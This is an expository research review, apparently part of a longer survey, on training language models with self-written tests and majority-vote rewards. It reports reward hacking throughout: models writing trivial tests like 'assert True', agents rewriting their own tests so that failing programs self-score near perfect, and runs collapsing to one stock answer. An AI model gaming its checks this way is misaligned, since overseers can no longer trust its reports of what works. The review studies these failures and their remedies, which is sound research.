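In programming, the checks can be unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected output. A computer fills in the verdict table by running every program on every test, so no judge can misread a solution. But the expected output still comes from the model that wrote the test. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) warns that such tests can share that model's blind spots or state the wrong output. Trivial tests also survive, since every program passes a valid Python test like "assert True".

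In *Learning to Solve and Verify*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write both programs and tests. When a program passed all its tests, both became training examples. They noticed that if every test expects the same output, such as "True", a program can pass by always returning it. They therefore selected tests that had varied expected outputs and together exercised as many branches of the program as possible. With these precautions, the model improved by 19.63% at writing programs and 17.49% at writing tests, relative to its starting performance.

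*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for training a 14-billion-parameter model to write unit tests. The method, CURE, uses true unit tests to determine which programs are correct. The simple reward was 1 if every correct program passed the model's test and 0 otherwise, so a test that accepted everything got full marks. The fuller reward also took account of how many wrong programs the test rejected. The simple reward led to more permissive tests, even though the programs were reliably labeled. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time under the simple reward and 36.5% under the fuller one. For tests with a wrong expected output, the rates were 14.7% and 9.1%.

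CURE's fuller reward resembles Sci-CoE's formula but has a better penalty, because a test that rejects a correct program loses more the more wrong programs it *accepts*, not the more it rejects. If p is again the chance that a test accepts every correct program and r the share of wrong ones it rejects, its expected reward for each wrong program is

p·r − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − 1.

This always rises with r, so even an unsure tester gains by being stricter about wrong programs. But Sci-CoE's (2p − 1)r falls as r rises when p is below 1/2, so an unsure verifier gains by being more lenient.

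### Training programs and tests without labels

*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest programming counterpart to Sci-CoE. One model writes eight programs and eight sets of tests for each problem, and a selection rule uses the pass/fail results to pick a consensus group of programs. Each program in the group receives a reward of 1. A test receives a reward of 1 if it accepts a program drawn from the group, so a test that accepts every program, such as "assert True", is always rewarded.

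To discourage trivial tests, Fan and colleagues use mutation testing, an old idea from software engineering. A tool makes small changes to the accepted program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The test earns extra reward according to the share of altered copies it rejects. The next table shows average scores on programming benchmarks with and without this extra reward, and scores for a comparison model trained on true solutions and tests.

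| Model size | Untrained | Without mutation reward | With mutation reward | True solutions and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.0 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
| 4 billion | 30.4 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| 7 billion | 34.7 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

For the largest model, nearly all the improvement disappears without the mutation reward. Fan and colleagues suggest that the tests had become trivial, but their measure of test quality can't confirm this. The measure averages the share of tests that a correct program passes with the share of altered programs that the tests reject. A model that wrote only "assert True" would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second, for an average of 50. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6, and the version trained without the mutation reward averaged 51.9.

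Sci-CoE's consensus term stops working when every solution passes, but mutating programs still produces new versions that are probably wrong. There is no equally mechanical way to produce a wrong copy of a written argument in chemistry. Mutation also doesn't help when the consensus program is itself wrong. If the task is to sort a list in ascending order and the consensus program sorts it in descending order, the tests that require descending order receive the highest reward.

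Fan and colleagues also found that, without labels, the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35.1 and 39.8 depending on the selection rule, and somebody in that position would not know which rule to choose. The share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated during training and sometimes rose. The scores in the table come from a version that uses ten labelled problems to readjust its rule before every step. Fixed rules with the same ten problems scored at most 37.4.

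Results were even worse when Fan and colleagues rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for writing programs that passed its own tests but did not train it to write better tests. Its score fell from 34.7 to 31.1 with tests written in advance and to 32.9 with fresh tests.

Before training, they also discard problems where the table of passes and failures contains only one distinct pattern. This would remove both earlier examples, the four copied format checks and the four perfect checks. The filter removed between 72% and 80% of the 5,000 training problems, but it runs only once, so it can't catch tests that become alike later.

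### Separating the two roles

A model that sees a program while writing tests for it can cheat in another way. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that when one model does both jobs, the reward for passing programs can outweigh the penalty for weak tests, so the model gains by writing easy ones. They split the jobs between two models and rewarded the tester for making programs fail. Rewarding the tester only for valid tests led it to settle on trivial ones, which inflated the programmer's reward. Rewarding only difficulty made training unstable, and an equal mix of the two rewards worked best.

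The method with opposed rewards compares every test with a true solution and corrects wrong expected outputs, so these results don't show whether opposed rewards would work without labels. A simpler precaution did almost as well at 7 billion parameters. A single model that wrote its tests without seeing the programs averaged 70.39 on programming benchmarks, compared with 70.72 for the two opposed models and 68.35 before training. The gap was wider at 3 billion parameters, where the single model averaged 64.67 and the opposed models averaged 66.15.

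*CoSPlay* (2026) applies related ideas while a model answers a question, without training it. It replaces tests that don't distinguish between programs and discards programs that fail every test. It handles a test that every program fails more cautiously, because that test may have found a bug they all share. Sci-CoE's consensus term, by contrast, can give the lowest possible reward to a check like this that disagrees with all the others.

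### Middling scores and empty programs

Verifiers can also collapse when their rewards come from true labels. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to write programs and to score them in pairs. A perfect verifier would give 1 to each correct program and 0 to each wrong one. They describe a "safe bet" collapse in which the verifier gives every program about 0.5, so its scores are never badly wrong but don't distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. To prevent this, they reward only scores within 0.2 of the true label.

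(The average reward doesn't fully explain this collapse. Without the 0.2 limit, their formula pays 1 minus the distance from the truth. If half the programs are correct, always answering 0.5 earns 0.5 on average, and so does always answering 1. The middling score only makes the reward steadier.)

The other collapse can occur when the verifier trains on pairs of wrong programs. The solver may then drift towards empty programs, which are very easy to recognise as wrong. An empty program earns the solver nothing, but the same network plays both roles, so it also receives the verifier's reward. Singh and colleagues now train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. They don't report how often either collapse occurred or how far it went.

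### Agents that write their own tests

The tests a model writes for itself can stop reflecting its real performance even if its parameters never change. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (July 2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues had seven language models write programs that play five Atari video games. Over ten rounds, each model could rewrite both its game-playing program and the tests that scored it. A hidden evaluation then measured how well the final program played.

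In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, but in 15 of them it played worse than random play. GPT-5.5's program for the game *Seaquest* got a perfect score on the model's tests but scored 0 in the game, where random play averages about 68.

Two details make the result less stark. Six of the 15 failures are in *Pong*, where these programs scored the minimum of −21, barely below the random-play average of −20.7. The hidden evaluation also changed the game's behaviour, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous move, and the models could not test for changes they didn't know about. Still, giving a self-score of 1 to a program that earns no points is a serious failure of testing.

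Guo and colleagues then tried to improve the models' own tests. One rule let the models strengthen their tests but not weaken them, and another required each new program to beat a trivial opponent. On *Breakout*, each rule made four of the six models play worse than they did with no rule. All six played better with a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and rejected clear regressions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0 points with this check. Part of the benefit comes from keeping the old program when a new one looks worse. In a smaller comparison that gave every method the same number of attempts, scores averaged 7.7 points without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided whether to keep the old program, and 15.4 with the hidden check.

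Self-written tests can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 recent models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. These checkers rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, most of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected everything. Some models had tried their checker only on solutions that shared its mistaken assumptions, and others submitted it without confirming that any correct solution passed. The study didn't involve training on agreement, and its tasks differ from Sci-CoE's science questions. But the results suggest that language models don't simply write permissive checks by default, and that the reward helped produce them.

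## How majority voting drives a question to one answer

A majority-vote reward uses only a count of the model's answers to each question, with no checks or judge. This makes the training simple enough that a short formula can describe it. The formula predicts that the most common answer to a question will replace all the others, whether or not it is right.

### How far one update can go

He, Zuo and colleagues derive the formula in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They start from a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's distributions over responses. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference.

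The best distribution for this objective has a known form. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Since the majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, responses that end in the majority answer get a factor of e^(1/β) and all the others get a factor of 1. If the majority answer starts with total probability p, one update can raise it to at most

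p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, each update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by at most e^(1/β). With β = 1 that factor is about 2.72. This is how far an answer that starts at 0.40 can rise:

| Updates | Highest possible odds | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 |

These are upper limits, because a real gradient update covers only part of the distance to the best distribution. The numbers are the same if the majority answer is wrong. A correct answer that started in second place at 0.35 would fall to 0.04 after three updates of the largest possible size.

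### From one update to certainty

He and colleagues then prove a theorem about repeating the update. It assumes that the same answer wins the vote at every step and that this answer's probability rises each time. Under these assumptions, the probability of the winning answer converges to 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. The probability of responses that lead to any other answer converges to 0. Responses that lead to the winning answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model could in principle still reach it by several lines of reasoning.

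Two details limit how far the theorem applies to real training. A probability that rises at every step could still level off at, say, 0.5, so the second assumption is not enough to prove the conclusion as stated. The geometric rate applies to the ideal case in which every update reaches its upper limit.

The derivation also replaces the reference with the current model after each update. If the reference stayed fixed at the original model, the penalty would keep the probability of the answer in the table from rising above 0.64, however long training lasted. In practice the penalty is usually too weak for this limit to matter. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000 and the limit practically 1.

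### Why scores rise at first

Sharpening raises accuracy when enough of the majorities are right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and on each the most common answer has a probability of 0.4. This answer is right on six questions. On the other four it is wrong, and the right answer has a probability of 0.2. The model's average accuracy is 32%. If every question converges to its majority answer, accuracy nearly doubles to 60%, although the most common answer to each question hasn't changed. On each of the other four questions, the chance of getting at least one right answer in sixteen tries falls from 97% to zero.

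The gains that Zuo and colleagues reported for TTRL in 2025 were often of about this size. They trained each model separately for each test. The table gives its accuracy on that test before and after training, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
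| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. When Zuo and colleagues trained the smallest model on each level separately, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Sharpening would produce this pattern, since a model's majority answer is more often right on easy questions.

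But sharpening can't be the whole explanation. If each question's majority answer stayed the same throughout training, final accuracy could not exceed the share of questions whose majority was right at the start. On AMC, another American mathematics competition, the smallest model ended more than 20 points above that limit. Many majorities must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training. These changes violated the theorem's first assumption and made the model more accurate.

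One reason could be that training on some questions helps with others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Another could be that the models learned to format their answers correctly. The smallest model's responses to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have continued generating text until it was cut off. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format.

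### Wrong labels that still teach

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model improved even though most of its pseudo-labels were wrong. At the start, label accuracy was 37%, but reward accuracy, the share of sampled answers given the correct reward, was 92%. Zuo and colleagues call the reason a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 12 and the vote picks 30, a response of 45 still correctly gets a reward of 0. The only mistakes are rewarding responses of 30 and not rewarding responses of 12.

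The most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's responses, so most wrong answers differed from the wrong pseudo-label. All the rewards are right on the 37% of questions with a correct label, and about 83% are right on the other 63% if correct answers are rare. This gives a rough total of 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.83, or about 0.89, which is nearly the reported figure. GPQA-Diamond offers only four options per question, so wrong answers can't vary as widely, which may partly explain the small gains there.

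Reward accuracy overstates the quality of these updates because it counts every response equally. When 16% of the responses in a group match a wrong pseudo-label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +2.29 and every other response −0.44. The update therefore reinforces the few wrongly rewarded responses most strongly and discourages any correct response along with the rest. Reward accuracy on that question also falls to 10% or less as the wrong answer grows from 16% of responses to 90%.

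*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on the whole batch of questions. A wrong pseudo-label pushes the parameters in a wrong direction, but if the errors on different questions are unrelated, these pushes largely cancel when training averages over the batch, leaving a smaller version of the update that true answers would give. In five models, the majority-vote update matched the true-answer update as closely as two independent true-answer updates matched each other.

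Whether the errors cancel depends on how they arise. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels preserved the direction of the update, while flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Wilson also found that the match holds only locally, at each checkpoint examined, and that training with true answers still produces better final results.

Two small experiments support the idea that training on wrong answers can improve performance on other problems. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on six problems, one at a time, with a reward that mostly favoured wrong responses. In each case, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside its training. They then chose 32 problems whose most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training on these problems, every pseudo-label was still wrong, but the model's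 scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

### The later fall

Shafayat and colleagues trained long enough to see the gains reverse. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same majority-vote reward. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 responses per question, on three sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older AIME problems, and the 17,398 harder problems of the DAPO set. They tested on problems from other competitions.

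At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy on all three training sets. On MATH and the AIME problems it matched training with true answers, and on DAPO it reached about 75% of that level. But the DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued past two passes through the data. In the DAPO run, which ended with the model giving a stock answer to nearly every question, the average reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply as accuracy fell.

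Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so a labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to choose when to stop.
- **Fixing the labels.** The original model voted once on every question, and training used those stored answers throughout. This stabilised training and gave about the same accuracy as SRT. Making all the answers identical no longer pays, because the stored answers differ from question to question.
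- **Choosing easier questions.** They kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's majority was largest, which needs no true answers. The model kept improving over three passes through this subset, and it reached about the level of training with true answers on the full set.

The fixed labels still contain all the original model's mistakes, so the second result suggests that the collapse came from updating the labels as the model changed, not from wrong labels alone.

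He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the fall. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards computed from the model's own outputs, and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses per question. Majority voting initially matched or beat training with true answers. Reward accuracy and test scores then fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

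(Step counts don't compare well between these papers. One thousand steps took He and colleagues through the data about four times, or nearly 70,000 questions with repeats. The DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step and peaked after fewer than 10,000.)

He and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limit of these rewards rather than an engineering problem. This is plausible given the theorem, but a search over settings for one small model can't establish it. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models from three families took between 14 and 195 steps to fall below 1% reward accuracy. Models that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers, so He and colleagues suggest choosing models for reinforcement learning by the step at which they collapse. They describe this test as needing no labels, but reward accuracy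 can't be computed without true answers.

### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

The five rewards in this experiment failed in three different ways.

Performance declined gradually with majority voting and with self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform. Neither method collapsed during the first pass through the data. The majority-voting reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can't raise it by changing the style of the text.

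A reward equal to the probability of the whole response made the responses too short. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. The model could get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning.

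Two entropy-based rewards led to repetition. They average uncertainty over all tokens, so padding a response with predictable text improves the score. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning average 0.5 bits of entropy each. Adding 400 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 bits each cuts the overall average to about 0.11 bits, though the reasoning tokens still average 0.5.

### One question at a time

He and colleagues also trained the same model on single problems, to separate sharpening on a question from the influence of other questions. They drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and ran 100 rounds of training on each, always starting from the original model. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model's most likely response stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two runs went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

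These runs used one of the entropy-based rewards, not a majority vote, so they support the general idea of sharpening more than the formula for votes. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-reward response was usually correct. It was usually correct in the two runs that went from wrong to right, even though the model's most likely response at the start was wrong. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

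### Two close answers

The theorem assumes that one answer wins every vote. This is reasonable if the most likely answer has 60% of the probability and the runner-up has 5%. But if they have 30% and 28%, a sample of eight responses will often put the runner-up ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely the runner-up is to take the lead permanently.

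They give each possible answer a logit, a number that determines its probability. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a tie has a gap of zero. After a vote among G sampled answers, the logit of answer a changes by

η × (share of votes for a) × (1 if a won, otherwise 0, minus the winner's share),

where η is the effective step size. Suppose B gets four of eight votes, D gets three, and another answer gets one. B's logit rises by 0.25η and D's falls by about 0.19η, so B gains 0.44η on D. If one voter had switched from B to D, D would have gained 0.44η on B.

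Near a tie, each answer wins about equally often, so the average push is close to zero and chance decides which way the gap moves. Once an answer pulls ahead, it wins more votes, and each win makes the next more likely. The early votes therefore matter most. In the limit of small steps, the runner-up's chance of winning is

P = Φᶜ(starting gap / (σ√η)),

where Φᶜ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and σ is a constant that adds up the noise of the votes over the race. An exact tie gives 0.5.

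Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a question that has ten options, two of which start close together in the lead. With eight samples per vote and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time, both in the formula and in simulations. By the time the lead had changed for the last time in 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the typical run was still far from settling. A probability of 0.30 means the starting gap is about half the size of the accumulated noise. Doubling the gap would cut the probability to about 0.15. Quartering the step size would have the same effect, because the formula contains its square root. A lower learning rate therefore makes the result less random by favouring the original leader, which helps only if that answer is right.

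In a real network the logits don't move independently, because changing a parameter to lower one answer's logit can lower another's too. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover. If the leading answer's logit is closely tied to those of the losing answers, it falls with them, and the runner-up can become the most likely answer. The simple formula leaves out spillover and fits real training badly, so Hwang and colleagues add a correction that they compute from the network before training starts.

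They tested their predictions on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for each. Before training, they simulated each question's race with the spillover included. The simulations predicted the final answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual results, and the corrected formula did almost as well as the simulations. The predicted probabilities ranked the questions well but were not always accurate in absolute terms.

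Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided once one answer reaches a probability of 0.95. They continued some runs for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 decided questions in those runs changed its answer. The answer that led at the start won for 83% of questions trained alone, but for only 68% when 64 questions were trained together.

For one of the models, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so random variation in the early votes sometimes makes the correct answer win. Hwang and colleagues suggest using their predictions to find the questions that are still undecided, where a few true labels would be most useful. But their experiments cover only single-letter answers given without prior reasoning.

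### How correct minorities disappear

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual mathematics problems while three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters reasoned at length and voted on free-form answers. It describes three phases on the problems that got worse. First, a correct answer and a plausible wrong one compete for the majority. Then each vote that the wrong answer wins lowers the probability of the correct one. Finally, the correct answer almost never appears and the vote stops changing.

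The loss was largest for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500. Among the problems it ended up getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of votes at the start and almost none by the final third of training. Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that needs no labels. It rose early and then dropped, and accuracy fell only afterwards. While the flip rate was high, 41.1% of responses were correct, compared with 3.3% after it dropped. But the flip rate also falls when problems settle on the right answer, so a drop alone doesn't show whether the majority answer is correct.

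Across models and tests, Lin and colleagues report that 21.6% of problems degraded and only 0.7% were newly learned. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by more than 20 points. It counts as learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and finishes at 50% or more. A problem that rises from 20% to 90% is therefore classed as "marginal stable" rather than learned, so the share of problems that genuinely improved must be higher than 0.7%.

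The figures for Llama on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. Lin and colleagues put 53.8% of problems in the degraded group, with an average loss of 63 points, and only 2.8% in the group that stayed right. With these shares, at most about a third of the final responses could be correct, but they report that accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% after training. Perhaps that score comes from an earlier checkpoint. The early loss of correct answers fits the other evidence well, but its exact size is uncertain.

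Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to the training:

- It reduces the reward on problems whose majority keeps changing.
- While a problem is contested, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It skips most updates on problems that were once contested but now have a dominant answer.

This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four mathematics tests from 42.3 to 45.5, and Qwen3-4B's from 57.6 to 59.7. On MATH-500 with Llama, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%, and accuracy was 57.3% instead of 52.1%. But Zuo and colleagues had reported 61.6% for plain TTRL with the same model and the same starting score, so some of that improvement may make up for a weak baseline. The method also can't preserve a correct answer that starts with a tenth of the votes, and it gives the small reward to popular wrong answers as readily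 as to right ones.

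## Why training on many questions can make every answer the same

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, so it predicts that a model will settle on one answer per question. It doesn't explain why the model in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question. It also doesn't explain why the number of training questions would matter as much as experiments suggest.

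### Stable with 128 questions, hacked with 512

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of the DAPO problems, ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in a set of 512, and roughly once in the largest.

Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions and turned into reward hacking with 512 or more. When the smaller sizes were repeated with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and the runs with 512 always did. All the runs had the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain the difference.

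He and colleagues suggest that a small set causes "localized overfitting", in which the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the original model reached 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512, so the larger set changed the model more, but these figures don't show why.

Shafayat and colleagues had already conjectured why this happens. When they trained a model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, it soon settled on an answer to each one, and accuracy stayed high. Training on a small set then stops by itself, because a question gives no gradient once all its sampled answers agree. A large set keeps supplying questions the model hasn't settled, and the easiest way to make the samples agree on all of them may be to give every question the same answer.

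A model can learn to give the same answer to every question without losing its other abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025), a paper on self-supervised training, compares models before and after majority voting on mathematics made them collapse. Their scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed. The paper suggests this is because the model still reasons in an orderly way but then writes a wrong, consistent answer in the final answer box.

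### A push that all questions share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns the conjecture into a mathematical model. Each question has two possible answers, + and −. Question i has a logit zᵢ, and the model answers + with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−zᵢ)), so a logit of 0 means 50%. The logit has two parts:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question. The coupling λ sets how strongly v moves each answer. In a language model, v could stand for a tendency to answer with a particular number or to give short answers.

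The model answers each question three times and takes a vote. A sampled + wins unless both of the other samples are −, which happens with probability (1 − p)². A sampled − wins unless both of the others are +, which happens with probability p². A + is therefore more likely to win than a − by p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. Multiplying by p(1 − p), which comes from the gradient and shrinks as the model becomes certain, gives the average push on the logit:

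F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

| Probability of + | Average push towards + |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.048 |
| 0.70 | 0.084 |
| 0.79 | 0.096 |
| 0.90 | 0.072 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 |

The push peaks at a probability of about 0.79, or a logit of 1.317. Below 0.5 the same values apply in the other direction.

Now suppose half the questions lean towards + with a logit of 0.5, and the other half lean towards − with a logit of −0.5. Their pushes on v cancel. If chance in the sampling then shifts every logit by 0.1 towards +, the first half pushes towards + with a strength of 0.067, and the second half pushes towards − with a strength of 0.047. The average push is about 0.01 towards +, so the shift grows.

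If the questions had started at logits of ±2, where the preferred answer has a probability of 88%, the same tilt would have produced an average push of about 0.004 towards −, and the tilt would have shrunk. A shared tilt therefore grows only while the model is undecided on enough questions. When the model is equally confident on every question, the tilt grows only if the logits are between −1.317 and 1.317, which correspond to probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79.

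### The critical number of questions

Each question eventually leaves this unstable range, because its own votes sharpen its answer. With N questions, each one supplies only 1/N of the training signal, so uᵢ moves more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter collects the signal from all of them and doesn't slow down. For a step size η,

rate of change of zᵢ = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average F over all questions).

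The coupling appears squared because it acts twice, first when a question changes v and again when v changes the answers. Doubling N doubles the time that questions spend undecided, and the tilt compounds throughout. By the time they leave the unstable range it has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

Λ = λ²N × ln(F* / F(a)).

Here F* is the largest possible push, 0.096, and F(a) is the push at the starting confidence a. For a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.058 and the logarithm is 0.514.

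In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely at a Λ of about 2.6, when the tilt had grown roughly thirteenfold. This makes the critical number of questions 2.6/(0.514λ²), or about 506 at a coupling λ of 0.1 and 126 at 0.2. The thresholds in the simulations were 536 and roughly 100. Across twelve sets of simulations, the critical Λ varied from 2.1 to 3.6, so the formula estimates the scale of the threshold well but not its exact value.

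The value of 506 falls between the 128 questions that He and colleagues found safe and the 512 they found unsafe. This is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose the coupling of 0.1 for the simulations rather than measuring it in a language model.

In the simulations, the majority answer was right on 80% of the questions at the start. Below the threshold, accuracy stayed near that level. Above it, the average reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every question had the same answer. Other settings mattered less than coupling or confidence:

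- Raising the batch size from 8 to 128 questions only moved the threshold from 355 to 765.
- Taking sixteen samples per question instead of three raised it to 1,557.
- When every question started with a probability of 80% or more for its preferred answer, none of them ever changed its answer, even with ten times as much training.

The last result fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that training stayed stable on the third of the DAPO problems with the largest majorities.

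Sharing parameters can also protect against collapse. Training on one question may strengthen the model's preferred answers to others, whatever those answers are, which moves all the questions out of the unstable range sooner. In the simulations with a coupling of 0.1, a protective coupling of 0.05 was enough to prevent collapse at every size up to 32,768 questions.

### Tests on a small network

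Ding then tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The model receives six digits and decides whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with true answers, it was right 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the version. Ding then continued training it with majority votes alone.

One version of the network couldn't develop a general preference for either answer. It processed the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second output from the first, so any preference for + on both inputs cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then added a bias that all questions shared, and at its two highest strengths 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Since the bias was the only change, this is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse.

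The ordinary network also became less stable as the number of questions grew. In one version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more.

The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured the couplings before training and used them to simulate 154 combinations of network, settings and number of questions. The predicted risk of collapse was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, but predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. The average predicted risk was 46%, whereas 71% of runs collapsed. The predictions were better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that didn't, they assigned the higher risk to the one that collapsed 87% of the time.

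The measurements can fail to predict collapse. For one ordinary network, they implied almost no growth of a shared tilt, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Some prediction errors arose because the couplings changed during training, but the couplings in the ordinary networks changed too little to explain the errors there.

### Balanced answers that are still wrong

Rewarding variety across questions is a natural remedy for a collapse in which every question gets the same answer. Ding adds a marginal-entropy bonus, β × H(p̄), where p̄ is the average probability of + over a batch and H is its entropy. The bonus is largest when + and − are equally common overall, so it counteracts a shift of all the answers in the same direction without disturbing a balanced batch.

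Near a balanced state, the growth rate of the tilt is proportional to

(slope of F) − 4β[p(1 − p)]².

When p is 0.5, the slope is 1/8 and the second term is β/4, so growth stops at β = 1/2. For other starting probabilities, a smaller β is enough. In the simulations, a bonus of this size prevented collapse and kept accuracy at about 78%.

In the Transformer, the bonus prevented identical answers but not wrong ones. Without the bonus, seven of eight runs collapsed to one answer. With β at 0.5 or more, none of 24 runs did, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned an arbitrary rule that assigned + to about half the questions and − to the rest. No simple feature of the digits matched this rule more than 58% of the time.

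The bonus only detects an imbalance in the total. A parameter change can move half the questions towards + and the other half towards − without affecting that total, and the same instability can amplify such a change. Once the bonus had suppressed the strongest shared direction, the next strongest became dominant. The bonus would also be harmful on a set of questions where, say, 90% of the true answers are +.

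### When errors cancel

Shared parameters can also correct errors, although Ding's theory makes them look dangerous. Wilson explains that models can learn from wrong labels because the errors cancel across a batch. Wilson compared the majority-vote and true-answer updates on the same sampled responses, storing a compressed copy of each response's gradient, which is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The update under either reward is a weighted sum of these same gradients.

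The comparison uses the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Even two true-answer updates don't match perfectly when they come from different questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, their cosine was 0.842. A majority-vote update on one half of the questions and a true-answer update on the other half had a cosine of 0.834, and two majority-vote updates had 0.831. Correcting for the differences between questions gives

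0.834 / √(0.842 × 0.831) ≈ 1.00.

The corrected cosine was within sampling error of 1 in all five Qwen and Llama models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

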